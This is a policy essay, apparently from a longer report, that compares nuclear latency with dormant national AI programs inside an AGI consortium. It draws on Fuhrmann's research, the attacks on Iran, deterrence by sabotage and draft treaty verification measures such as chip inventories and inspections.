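A state that already has an enrichment plant can build a bomb sooner, because the plant itself is slow and difficult to build. Of the eighteen countries that have tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, only seven have succeeded, and they took 15 years on average to build a large plant. A mature program is also harder to destroy, because its plants are scattered, some are underground, and bombing an operating reactor could spread radiation. But enrichment work can alarm other governments. In the early 1980s, Argentina and Belgium could probably have built a bomb about equally fast. Argentina was working on enrichment, which worried its neighbors, while Belgium had closed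 its reprocessing plant in 1974 and nobody gave much thought to a Belgian bomb.

A state's threat to build a bomb is believable when a vital interest is at stake, because the state would then have more to gain from the bomb than to lose from sanctions.

Restraint means having no dedicated weapons program. Fuhrmann defines a nuclear program as unrestrained when leaders have decided to build the bomb, have made it a high priority with broad support at home, and don't intend to turn back. Rivals have less reason to attack a restrained program. Deterrence by proliferation depends on restraint, because a rival that expects the bomb anyway gains nothing by holding back. But a state that convinces everyone of its restraint can't also deter rivals with the suspicion that it already has a bomb, so it has to choose which threat to rely on.

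Restraint may also fail to influence a rival that has another enemy. South Korea could have promised to stay non-nuclear as long as North Korea did, but the North was arming against the United States and tested its first bomb in 2006.

### What the statistics show

The first statistical evidence was encouraging for latent states. Fuhrmann and Tkach checked, for every pair of countries in every year from 1945 to 2000, whether one had started a militarized dispute with the other. They counted a state as latent if it had even a laboratory-scale enrichment or reprocessing plant. With other factors held at their averages, latent states were nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a dispute. The result held when they accounted for active weapons programs. They stressed that this was a correlation and that latency might not be the cause.

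Mehta and Whitlark's *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared several measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". In a passage Fuhrmann quotes, they add that latency does not broadly substitute for a working arsenal.

Fuhrmann wrote his 2024 book partly to improve on both studies. With nuclear engineers at Texas A&M and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, he identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. He also classified each country's program as restrained or unrestrained and tested the two groups separately.

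Fuhrmann explained one of the tests in a talk at UCLA in December 2024. It covers pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010 and uses their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were. He matched pairs in which one rival became latent with similar pairs in which neither did, then compared how much that similarity changed in each group, a method known as difference-in-differences. Because the method compares changes rather than levels, it would largely account for latent states having had worse enemies from the start. It can still mislead if something else, such as a new government, changed a state's nuclear program and its foreign relations at the same time.

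When a state with a restrained program became latent, its rival's foreign policy moved 8 to 12 percent closer to its own, and the effect lasted at least six years. When the program was unrestrained, their foreign policies moved 10 to 32 percent further apart.

In *Reaping Rewards*, Fuhrmann (2024) applies the same general approach to fatal military disputes, international crises and US troop deployments. Latent states with restrained programs had fewer crises. Those allied with the United States eventually got more American troops, which Fuhrmann attributes to Washington's fear that they would otherwise build a bomb. Their rivals were also less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Without restraint, latency deterred conflict much less reliably, and it brought arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

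This division explains a good part of the disagreement with Mehta and Whitlark. If latency helps restrained states and harms the rest, a study that pools them will find an effect somewhere in between. The midpoints of Fuhrmann's ranges for foreign policy are a gain of 10 percent for restrained states and a loss of 21 percent for the rest. With those figures, the average effect would be close to zero if two thirds of the latent states were restrained, and latency would look harmful if fewer were. That could easily be the case, because 22 of the 31 latent states in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data had built plants with military uses.

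The studies also differ somewhat in what they test. A state can face more sanctions yet have fewer crises, so evidence that latency provokes coercion doesn't contradict every benefit on Fuhrmann's list. And a latent state may be worse protected than a nuclear-armed one but better protected than it would be with no nuclear program. Fuhrmann himself predicts that the benefits will be small and inconsistent.

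Fuhrmann's findings depend heavily on how he sorts programs into restrained and unrestrained. He recorded what each state was doing, but its rivals acted on what they believed it was doing, and officials in the same government often disagreed about that. He acknowledged the difficulty in the talk and said he regards the statistics as secondary to his 20 case studies. The UN votes are also an indirect sign of influence. A rival that votes with a latent state more often may be afraid of it, or may have found a common enemy or a better trading partner.

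### The best moment to bargain

*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) argues that states using the threat of a bomb to get concessions from the United States have a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. If a state is far from a bomb, the threat is too remote to justify concessions. Once the state can make fissile material and turn it into a weapon, Washington may conclude that the state will build the bomb whatever it is offered.

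A little arithmetic shows why leverage can rise and then fall. Let p be the chance that the state builds a bomb if Washington refuses its demand, and q the chance that it builds one even if Washington agrees. A concession then buys a reduction in risk of

p − q.

To use invented numbers, a state just starting out might have p at 10 percent and q at 2 percent, so a concession is worth the difference, 8 percentage points. For a state halfway along, with p at 60 and q at 15, it is worth 45 points. For a state on the threshold, with p at 90 and q at 70, it is worth only 20 points, although that state's threat is the most believable of the three.

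Fuhrmann disagrees with Volpe and holds that being closer to a bomb is generally better for deterrence. He thinks even an advanced state can keep q low by accepting inspections and avoiding work on explosives, and Japan is his best example. The two claims are easier to reconcile than they seem because deterring an attack is different from extracting a concession. A rival deciding whether to attack a nearly nuclear state has to consider what happens if the attack fails, and that risk remains even if the rival already expects the state to build a bomb. A government deciding whether to offer concessions in return for restraint cares mostly about whether the state will actually hold back.

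### Iran

Iran's leaders said openly that they wanted latency to protect them. In 2005 former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani predicted that once Iran had mastered the fuel cycle, its neighbors would see that attacking it was "foolhardy".

There is strong evidence that Iran had a nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and 1990s, but experts disagree about its intentions after 2003. American intelligence agencies thought it was hedging. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the old program.

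In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged that Iran had the technology for latent deterrence but not the reputation. Some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build a bomb, which ruled out deterrence by proliferation and led to calls for an attack. He thought Iran could still rely on deterrence by delayed attack or by doubt if it convinced others that its program would survive a first strike. This might be easier than it seemed, he wrote, because Iran could move and hide its centrifuges and uranium.

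Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025. Nine days later the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear site at Isfahan. On February 28, 2026, the two countries went to war with Iran again. There is no public evidence that Iran had tried to build a bomb in the eight months between the attacks.

One reading is that hedging failed. The program brought Iran years of sanctions and then two attacks, neither of which it deterred. Mehta and Whitlark had warned in 2017 that latency was more likely to damage Iran's economy and security than to help them. The attacks also count against the part of Fuhrmann's theory about survival. Iran's enrichment plants were operating and dispersed, and Fordow lay about 300 feet under a mountain. Each of these features should have made an attack less attractive, but Iran was still attacked.

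On the other reading, Iran's mistake was to stop short of building a bomb. North Korean officials once showed visiting Americans a jar of plutonium and called it "our deterrent". North Korea later tested a bomb, and no country has invaded it. Iraq and Libya had no bombs, and foreign powers helped overthrow their governments in 2003 and 2011. An Iranian leader could reasonably conclude that latency attracted hostility without providing the protection of a weapon.

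That conclusion leaves out the risk of an attack while Iran was building the weapon. Even with the uranium in hand, Iran would have needed months to build one. Israel and the United States were watching closely and would probably have attacked sooner if they had seen it start. North Korea was better protected at that stage because its artillery could shell Seoul.

Volpe's argument fits Iran rather well. In 2015, when Iran was still months from having enough material for a bomb, it traded limits on its program for sanctions relief. Ten years later it was about a week away and got nothing comparable. But by then Iran also had less reason to trust another deal, because the United States had abandoned the 2015 one while Iran was still complying.

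Iran is also an awkward case for Fuhrmann's classification. If the American intelligence assessment was right, Iran's leaders hadn't decided to build a bomb, so the program was restrained by his definition, but the attackers treated it as unrestrained. Fuhrmann can answer that perceptions matter most, and his own warning in April shows that he expected trouble. But a government planning its policy can't control what its enemies believe about its program.

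Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, written after both attacks, still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well positioned. Hardly anyone thinks they are racing to a bomb. They are also American allies, so if a rival leaves them alone, it is hard to know whether it fears a bomb they might build or the ones America already has. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* notes that many people worry about Iran's enrichment plants but few about Germany's part in the European enrichment company Urenco. A dormant AI program in the Netherlands would probably cause less alarm than the same program in China, even if China followed the rules carefully.

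### Threats that could bring an AGI consortium about

Countries might first use latent AI capacity to get the United States to join a consortium. Forethought lists threats that other countries could make if the United States tried to build AGI alone. Those in the chip supply chain could withhold chips and lithography machines from American companies, or sell them to China. Countries could close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. Some could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centers or even war.

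Two more of the threats depend on building capacity. The other democracies could start the rival "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that competes with Boeing. If it had time to become a serious competitor, they could threaten to cut corners on safety and race faster, or to sell their model weights to China. They could also buy as many chips as possible and announce that they would use them only in an international project.

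The plan to buy chips is more like a reprocessing plant than a verbal warning is. It costs money, which shows that the buyers are serious, and it shortens the time they would need if the talks failed. The promise to use the chips only in a joint project is meant to reassure, but it is weak because the same chips would work just as well in a national program. An American negotiator might suspect that the buyers would keep that option after signing.

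An Airbus for AGI would take far longer, perhaps the four years that Leicht allows for a comparable project. If AGI were two years away, the United States could ignore the threat, finish first and negotiate from a much stronger position. Forethought therefore places this threat in scenarios where AGI is further away.

Forethought adds that these threats may not have to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. Under the draft treaty, it would keep a majority of the votes and a large share of the profits. In the arithmetic above, even a small p − q can justify a concession if the concession is small enough. The same reasoning limits what the other countries can ask for, since demanding an equal say in the project would require a threat that Washington really believed.

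Forethought also expects governments to behave differently if they think AGI is close and that whoever builds it first could leave them powerless. Threats that now sound absurd, such as a cyberattack on an ally, would then become more believable but also more dangerous to make. Iran's experience suggests that a state facing a threat it regards as existential may act before the other side has decided anything.

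### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No state would try to seize a monopoly on powerful AI, because its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

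The sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what a rival was training. Insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil the training run, so that the model turned out worse than expected. If that failed, a state could openly attack the data center's cooling or the power plants that supplied it, and as a last resort it could bomb the site. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

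A consortium could make the same threat of sabotage against a member that restarted its program. Unlike the latent nuclear threats, sabotage wouldn't take years to prepare. It also aims to deny the other side what it wants rather than punish it afterward. A member would have little reason to attempt a restart that others could easily spoil.

Data centers are also easier targets than nuclear plants in some respects. They are large buildings above ground that depend on power and cooling, and bombing one would release no radiation. But many also run computer systems for hospitals, banks and government offices. An attacker would have to accept disrupting these services, and perhaps angering foreign companies whose data was inside. A dormant program therefore has some protection if it shares commercial data centers, and much less if it has a large site of its own. Even a successful attack could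 leave the model weights intact, since a copy is small enough to store easily elsewhere.

The scheme requires states to observe one another's progress, which the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues is harder than its proponents admit in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A satellite can find a new data center, but it can't show that researchers inside have discovered a much better training method. A state might miss such a discovery and act too late, or imagine one and attack a harmless project.

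*Superintelligence Strategy* partly anticipates this. It assumes that spying on AI developers is relatively easy, and it recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would respond to specific actions. It also suggests inspections, and locating data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

This is a fair answer to the problem of learning what a rival is doing, at least while companies' security remains weak, but it helps less in deciding when to act. Even a spy with full access to a project could report only what the current model does, and governments might still disagree about whether the next one would give its owner a lasting advantage. The United States knew a good deal about Iran's program, and its own agencies had concluded that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, but it attacked anyway. Better information might prevent some mistaken attacks,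 but governments with the same information can still set different thresholds for attacking.

### Would a threat to restart deter anyone?

If the consortium existed, a member with a dormant program might fear that the others would deny it access to new models or rewrite the treaty against its interests. That member could make versions of all three threats in Fuhrmann's theory. The AI versions in the table are inferences from the nuclear cases.

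| Nuclear threat | AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by proliferation | "We will resume frontier training" | The new model arrives late and may trail the consortium's |
| Deterrence by delayed attack | "We will build an AI system for cyberattacks and use it against you" | The target can retaliate, and may have better AI defenses |
| Deterrence by doubt | Letting others suspect a secret advanced model | Invites sabotage or expulsion from the consortium |

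The threat to resume training is the most natural of these, and it could work even if the member making it had little chance of overtaking the consortium. The estimates of catch-up time showed that most members could not overtake a consortium that kept advancing, but a restart could still end its monopoly. Other members might follow, the consortium might feel it had to hurry, and a hastily built model could be dangerous to everyone. A consortium founded to prevent a race would have good reason to avoid that outcome.

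To see what such a threat is worth, we can use the same arithmetic as before with one addition. Let p be the chance that the member restarts if the others mistreat it, q the chance that it restarts even if they treat it fairly, and r the chance that a restart succeeds despite embargoes and sabotage. Fair treatment then reduces the risk of a rival program by

(p − q) × r.

If the others put p at 50 percent, q at 20 percent and r at 50 percent, the reduction is 15 percentage points. These numbers are also invented, but they show how quickly a threat can shrink.

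An unclear threshold narrows the gap between p and q. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI capability rises gradually, and a state can cross a line without a single obvious decision. If nobody has defined the offense that would justify a restart, the others may expect the member to complain and do nothing, which lowers p. They may also suspect that the member is already restarting if nobody can say where permitted training ends and a restart begins, which raises q. The agreed trigger that Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend for Europe would help raise p but do little to lower q, since the others would still wonder what the program was doing in the meantime.

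The delay in the benefit mainly reduces r. A member that needed a year to produce a useful model would give the others a year to cut off its chips, hire away its engineers or spoil its training runs. The others might also discount the harm because it lay in the future. AI moves so fast that even a few months' delay could make the restarted program's first model obsolete compared with the consortium's best.

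The member could raise r by buying more chips, keeping a larger team together and rehearsing the restart, all of which would make its threat more believable. But these steps would also look like preparations to leave, so q would rise along with r. This is Volpe's problem again, and it suggests that a moderately prepared program might bargain better than one that was ready to restart immediately.

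The threat to restart would therefore work best against a wrong that was serious but slow. If the United States gradually restricted the other members' access to the consortium's models, they would have an obvious reason to restart their own programs and months or years in which to do it. A quarrel over fees would be too minor to justify a restart. If the United States suddenly seized the project's data centers and used AGI to gain a decisive advantage, a restart would come too late, much as a Polish bomb program begun in 1939 would have. Forethought's kill switches would be better suited to that emergency, provided they still worked after the seizure.

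A competitor outside the consortium could weaken a member's threat to restart its national program, even when the consortium's wrongdoing was gradual. If China stayed out and the consortium were racing to stay ahead of it, the consortium might already be cutting corners and denying members access for fear of leaks. A Dutch or Japanese threat to restart would then change little, because the consortium would worry mainly about China, as North Korea worried mainly about the United States.

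## How a consortium could monitor and cap dormant capacity

A member that hoped to bargain with its dormant capacity would have to show that the capacity was idle, because a threat to restart gains nothing if the other members think it has already restarted. Its partners would probably also want the capacity to stay small. Nuclear inspectors have half a century of experience checking that dangerous equipment stays in civil use, but governments have had much less success limiting how much of it a state may own.

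### What nuclear inspectors check

Nuclear safeguards begin with accounting for material. A plant's operator measures its nuclear material at the start of a period, adds what arrives, subtracts what leaves, and compares the result with what is there at the end. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft AI treaty that borrows from nuclear ones, reports that the IAEA monitors more than 700 sites and has over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place.

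Nuclear material accounts never balance exactly. At full capacity, the Rokkasho plant in Japan should separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 percent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity for plutonium, so inspectors also need seals and cameras.

These checks don't limit how close a state may come to a bomb, since only diverting or hiding material breaks the rules. Since 2004 the IAEA has regularly concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It would reach the same conclusion even if someone in Tokyo thought of the plutonium as a hedge, because the finding is about what Japan does with the material.

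Iraq exposed a different weakness. In the 1980s, inspectors found nothing wrong at its declared sites while it ran a large secret weapons program elsewhere. They learned the program's size only after the 1991 war. In 1997, the IAEA's board responded by approving the Model Additional Protocol, which states can sign on top of their ordinary safeguards agreements. A state that signs it must also declare its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs that can pick up traces of undeclared enrichment. By June 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, 144 states allowed such visits.

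The protocol lets inspectors look for what a state has left out of its declaration, but it doesn't require any state to reduce its nuclear capacity. A government could sign it and then start building a larger enrichment plant, provided it declared the plant.

### Why limits on enrichment met resistance

In February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed a cap under which suppliers would refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Investigators had just exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

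States without such plants saw this as adding a second division between haves and have-nots to the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and as a breach of their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology. Some objectors were American allies, including Canada, which mines uranium and did not want to give up the chance to enrich it. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most of this trade, settled for conditions that buyers must meet. The United Arab Emirates renounced both technologies in a 2009 agreement with the United States, but few others have followed.

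The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Its limits applied to one country under heavy sanctions and expired in stages. A general cap is harder to get countries to accept because it locks in their current ranking. If an AGI consortium froze each member's share of AI chips, the United States would keep most of them, and the countries with the fewest would have the strongest reason to object.

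### Two plans for AI

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at everything, could cause human extinction. Their proposed treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would form an executive council, a technical body would carry out inspections, and other states would join.

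Plan A, a scenario running to 2040 that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, also begins with a US-China agreement. But companies would keep training better models in data centers that both governments audit, and superintelligence would not arrive until around 2040.

A consortium could use many of the tools in both plans, since both have to deal with states that could race but have promised not to. Neither plan creates a consortium with a monopoly, though Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored AI project as one condition for ending the halt.

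| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Banned above 10^24 FLOP; needs approval above 10^22 | Allowed up to a capability ceiling that rises over time |
| Number of chips | Council may cap yearly production | Keeps growing under joint audit |
| Research on better methods | Mostly banned | Mostly public |
| Model weights | Existing models stay in use | Stay locked in guarded data centers |
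| If the deal ends | A departing state first gives up its large clusters | Each side destroys its new chips and falls back on an agreed reserve |

### Counting and locating chips

A chip inventory is the nearest equivalent to accounting for nuclear material. Under the draft treaty, each member would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, with serial numbers where available, and would update the register every 90 days. Members would announce transfers two weeks ahead. Broken chips would count until inspectors certified their destruction.

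New chips would be easier to track than older ones. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so inspectors could record most of them at the factory. They would have to trace older chips through sales records, power use, satellite images and informants. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial summary of the plan by a blogger who helped write it, reports an estimate that these methods would find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

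Epoch AI's figures imply that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, so the remaining 1.5 percent would still be about 30,000, enough to pass the draft treaty's training limit in about nine hours at full speed. The 1.5 percent estimate also assumes much better records than anyone outside China has today. Epoch AI's low and high estimates for smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million.

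The two plans differ on how dangerous this remainder is. The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project with such a small share of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues, replying to a similar argument, say the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because a given number of chips can train the same model however many others exist. Each view suits its own plan. Scher and colleagues propose a halt, during which even a small hidden program could eventually overtake everyone because nobody else moves ahead. The AI Futures Project's consortium would keep advancing, so a hidden program would probably stay behind, though it could still build something dangerous.

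Members that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, either could block an inspection of itself, while a smaller member could not.

An inventory makes it harder to build up a reserve in secret. It doesn't slow the use of a declared reserve, so a member that registered every chip could still be ready to restart the next morning. It also doesn't cover people or methods.

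### Concentrating chips in monitored data centers

Inspectors can also check what chips are doing if the chips are in a limited number of places. Scher and colleagues therefore propose moving all clusters above the 16-chip limit into declared data centers. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work. Inspectors would stay on site with cameras and power meters, and would rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

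A government that wanted to restart its program would first have to expel the inspectors or deceive them. Expelling them would warn everyone else, who could then start responding before training began. But the chips would still be on the government's territory. North Korea's plutonium was also on its own territory when it expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002. Within months the country was reprocessing spent fuel, and nobody stopped it.

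Inspectors could lengthen the delay by replacing the cables between chips with slower ones. With current methods, chips training a model have to exchange data much faster than chips running a finished one, so slower cables would make large training runs impractical but still allow ordinary AI services. A state that wanted to restart its program would have to rewire its data centers under the inspectors' cameras.

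The draft treaty also requires a departing member to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment before it leaves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such rule, so a state can acquire nuclear plants as a member and keep them when it withdraws. The draft's rule would remove most of a dormant program's hardware just when the program was about to become useful. A government set on racing might ignore the rule, but the other members could then respond to a clear violation. The draft allows them to resort to sabotage or military strikes if sanctions and other pressure fail.

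None of these tools is ready. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring built into the chips to take two to five years, so they rely on people in the meantime. Alexander estimates one to two years for the monitoring equipment in Plan A. The tools also work only at sites that inspectors know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on checking data centers without relying on their chips, leaves undeclared sites out of its scope and treats them as more a political problem than a technical one.

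### Limiting training runs

The draft treaty connects its limit on training to its limit on unregistered clusters. A cluster at the limit of sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. Anyone planning a training run between those thresholds would submit the code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site, and it could use only methods from an approved list.

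Inspectors would therefore see how large each declared run was and how it worked. The limit would mainly keep a dormant program from practicing with the largest models. It would not affect the program's chips, and at the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, better methods would weaken the limit 27-fold in three years. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council extended it.

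Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit the computing that goes into them instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Plan A's capability ceiling faces the same problem, and it also requires two rival governments to agree repeatedly on when to raise it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that the plan explains in detail how to monitor compute but has no real procedure for making these decisions. That procedure would matter a great deal to members with dormant programs, because their reserves would fall further behind each time the ceiling rose unless they could use the new models.

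### Whether the chip stock should grow

The two plans differ most in how they treat growth, and the draft treaty comes closer to capping latency itself. Its council could limit yearly chip production to replacements and a modest expansion, so that no member could stockpile enough chips for a quick breakout. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the council's unanimous approval, because a factory can keep producing chips for years after its owner leaves the treaty.

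Plan A would instead build many more chips and slow the improvement of training methods. Guards can keep chips in a data center, but a better training method can spread to a hidden project as soon as a few people know it. Extra chips would also let developers choose safer methods that use computing power less efficiently.

This choice makes the race faster if the agreement collapses. In Gan's model, two years of growth in compute during a pause cut the rival's catch-up time from 12 months to less than 6. To address this, Plan A proposes putting new American data centers in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where neither owner could defend them against its rival. If the agreement failed, each side would destroy its own chips there to stop the other from seizing them. Each would then fall back on a smaller stock of stored chips, sized to reflect the balance of power before the deal.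 Members of a consortium could negotiate reserves in the same way, although countries that started with few chips would again dislike the formula.

In the discussion of Plan A's release, one contributor to the plan argued for the reverse, limiting the supply of chips while research continues. The contributor thinks this might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Chips are easier to ration than progress in methods. The plan's defenders concede in *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* that tradable quotas, which they propose for several other purposes, would be difficult to apply to such progress.

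### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much more efficient to train, along with work on better AI chips. Research on particular uses such as drug discovery could continue. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute would fail without these bans, perhaps suddenly, since the invention of the transformer alone cut the compute required about sevenfold. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it.

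To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organizations whose work came close to what the ban prohibits. This would slow the improvement that lets an idle stock of chips do more each year. It couldn't remove what people already know, and a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to notice than a data center.

The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite approach in its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, which recommends publishing almost all code, methods and experiments. Outside experts could then check companies' safety claims, and companies would have less reason to race for discoveries that they would have to share. By the project's own very rough estimates, about 67 percent of progress in methods would leak under this arrangement, and 14 percent would leak even if researchers had to stay inside a sealed site.

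Critics of Plan A fear that someone will publish a method so efficient that anybody could build a dangerous system on modest hardware. One of them called for security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. A member of the project answered that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant in the discussion asked what secrecy would achieve if the American and Chinese governments both knew the method, since each could then use it without telling the other.

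Open research would keep the engineers in every member's dormant program up to date, so a government that wanted openness to maintain its own reserve would also be helping its rivals' reserves. A ban would leave engineers with the methods they had when it began, but nobody else would get ahead either.

### Deleting or locking away weights

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium can be in only one place at a time, so removing any leaves a shortfall in the stock. Model weights can be copied without changing the original, so inspectors could watch a member delete its declared copies but could never be sure that no others existed.

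Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would let people continue to run models that had already exceeded its training limit of 10^24 FLOP. They count between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025, many of which anyone could download. The treaty would ban only further training of these models above 10^23 FLOP.

Plan A focuses on new models. Their weights would stay in guarded data centers. Outgoing traffic from research sites would be capped at about one megabyte a second, and a copy of everything sent would be public. At that rate, copying out a terabyte-sized model would take about 12 days. Alexander's claim that stealing the weights over the network would take decades must assume either far larger models or a thief who could use only a small fraction of the traffic. The cap would protect a smaller model only if someone also inspected the outgoing traffic.

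Locked weights would deny a dormant program the newest models but not those it already had, which may be the largest gap in the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Newer models do seem able to, so a treaty signed today would probably also have to require monitoring of what existing models were doing, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

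### What openness exposes

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals seldom limit their weapons because of a problem with monitoring. It has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. To simplify, let L be the least monitoring that would reassure the others and H the most that the inspected state could safely allow. An agreement needs some amount of monitoring m such that

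L ≤ m ≤ H.

If L is greater than H, no such amount exists, even if both sides would be better off with fewer weapons.

After the 1991 war, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors in Iraq partly because it feared they would help the Americans find targets. The fear was reasonable. The United States bombed Iraq in December 1998, and American newspapers reported the next month that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

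The danger of inspecting a data center depends on what inspectors see. Its location reveals little, because satellites can already find the large ones. The code, data and weights inside are more sensitive, since a rival could copy them. The draft treaty would also give the United States and China everything the technical body learned, so a Japanese or Dutch government would be opening its reserve to the two countries best able to steal from it or destroy it.

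Concentrating the chips also makes a dormant program more exposed. Scher and colleagues say that chips in a few known places are easier to disable, and they count this as an advantage. They would also keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible, to simplify inspection. A dormant program would then lose the protection of sharing a building with hospital and bank systems. A consortium might welcome this, because its members would have less to fear from a reserve that others could easily disable, but the member that owned the reserve might decide it was hardly worth having.

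Better technology could raise H. Brazil used a crude version in 2004, when it hid parts of its centrifuges behind screens but let the IAEA verify the uranium passing through the machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes something similar for data centers. Devices on every cable in and out would record a cryptographic fingerprint of the data that reveals nothing about its contents. An auditor could later demand the original data, confirm that it matched the fingerprint, and have a secure facility check it for violations. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that researching such methods now would reduce the security concerns that could otherwise block an agreement. However, these devices would not hide or protect the building.

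Monitoring would put research staff at greater risk than machines. Inspectors who interview researchers and track their jobs would end up with a list of the people a restart would depend on. The consortium could use the list to recruit them, and an enemy could use it to target them for attack. Israel killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists in June 2025. A government might therefore refuse to name its researchers even if it accepted cameras in every data center.

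### People

A consortium that caps a member's chips can't also cap how many of that member's citizens understand AI, but it could at least keep track of the most important ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. David Luan, who led an AGI laboratory at Amazon, estimated that fewer than 150 people are worth trusting with an enormous compute budget.

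Governments have tried several ways to keep weapons scientists from working for adversaries. After the Second World War, the United States brought German rocket engineers to America to work on its missiles. In 1992 Congress offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. In 1994 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia opened the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It paid former Soviet weapons scientists to stay in their own countries and do civil research.

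The evidence on such grants is mixed. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). Roughly a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were less willing. But the scientists might not have acted as they answered, and those who won grants may have already differed from the rest. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for the US Congress, examined a similar program at the Department of Energy. In the projects it reviewed, more than half of the scientists the program had paid claimed no weapons experience, and some institutes were using the money to recruit younger staff.

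Those programs aimed to stop skills from spreading abroad. Russia was allowed to keep its weapons institutes, and the grants helped some of them survive. A consortium worried about a member's dormant program would have a different aim, because a researcher who stayed at home in a civil job would still be available for a restart.

Civil work may also preserve AI skills better than it preserved weapons skills. A warhead designer who moves to medical research slowly loses practice, but an engineer who moves from frontier models to robots keeps training large models. The draft treaty encourages this kind of applied work. To take people out of a national reserve, the consortium would probably have to hire them itself, and they might still go home if their government asked them to.

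Grants that mattered to a Russian physicist in 1994 would be too small to tempt a leading AI researcher, but the consortium could afford to pay more. Paying 150 researchers $10 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of what Leicht's frontier project would spend annually. The consortium would have to keep paying for as long as the agreement lasted, and universities would produce new candidates for the grants every year.

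## What happens when every member can restart

Inspectors can slow a dormant program, but they can't remove what its engineers know. Several members of an AGI consortium might therefore be able to restart their programs at once, and each would have to plan for the others doing so. American officials faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons in 1946 and proposed deliberately spreading the dangerous plants among many countries.

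### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

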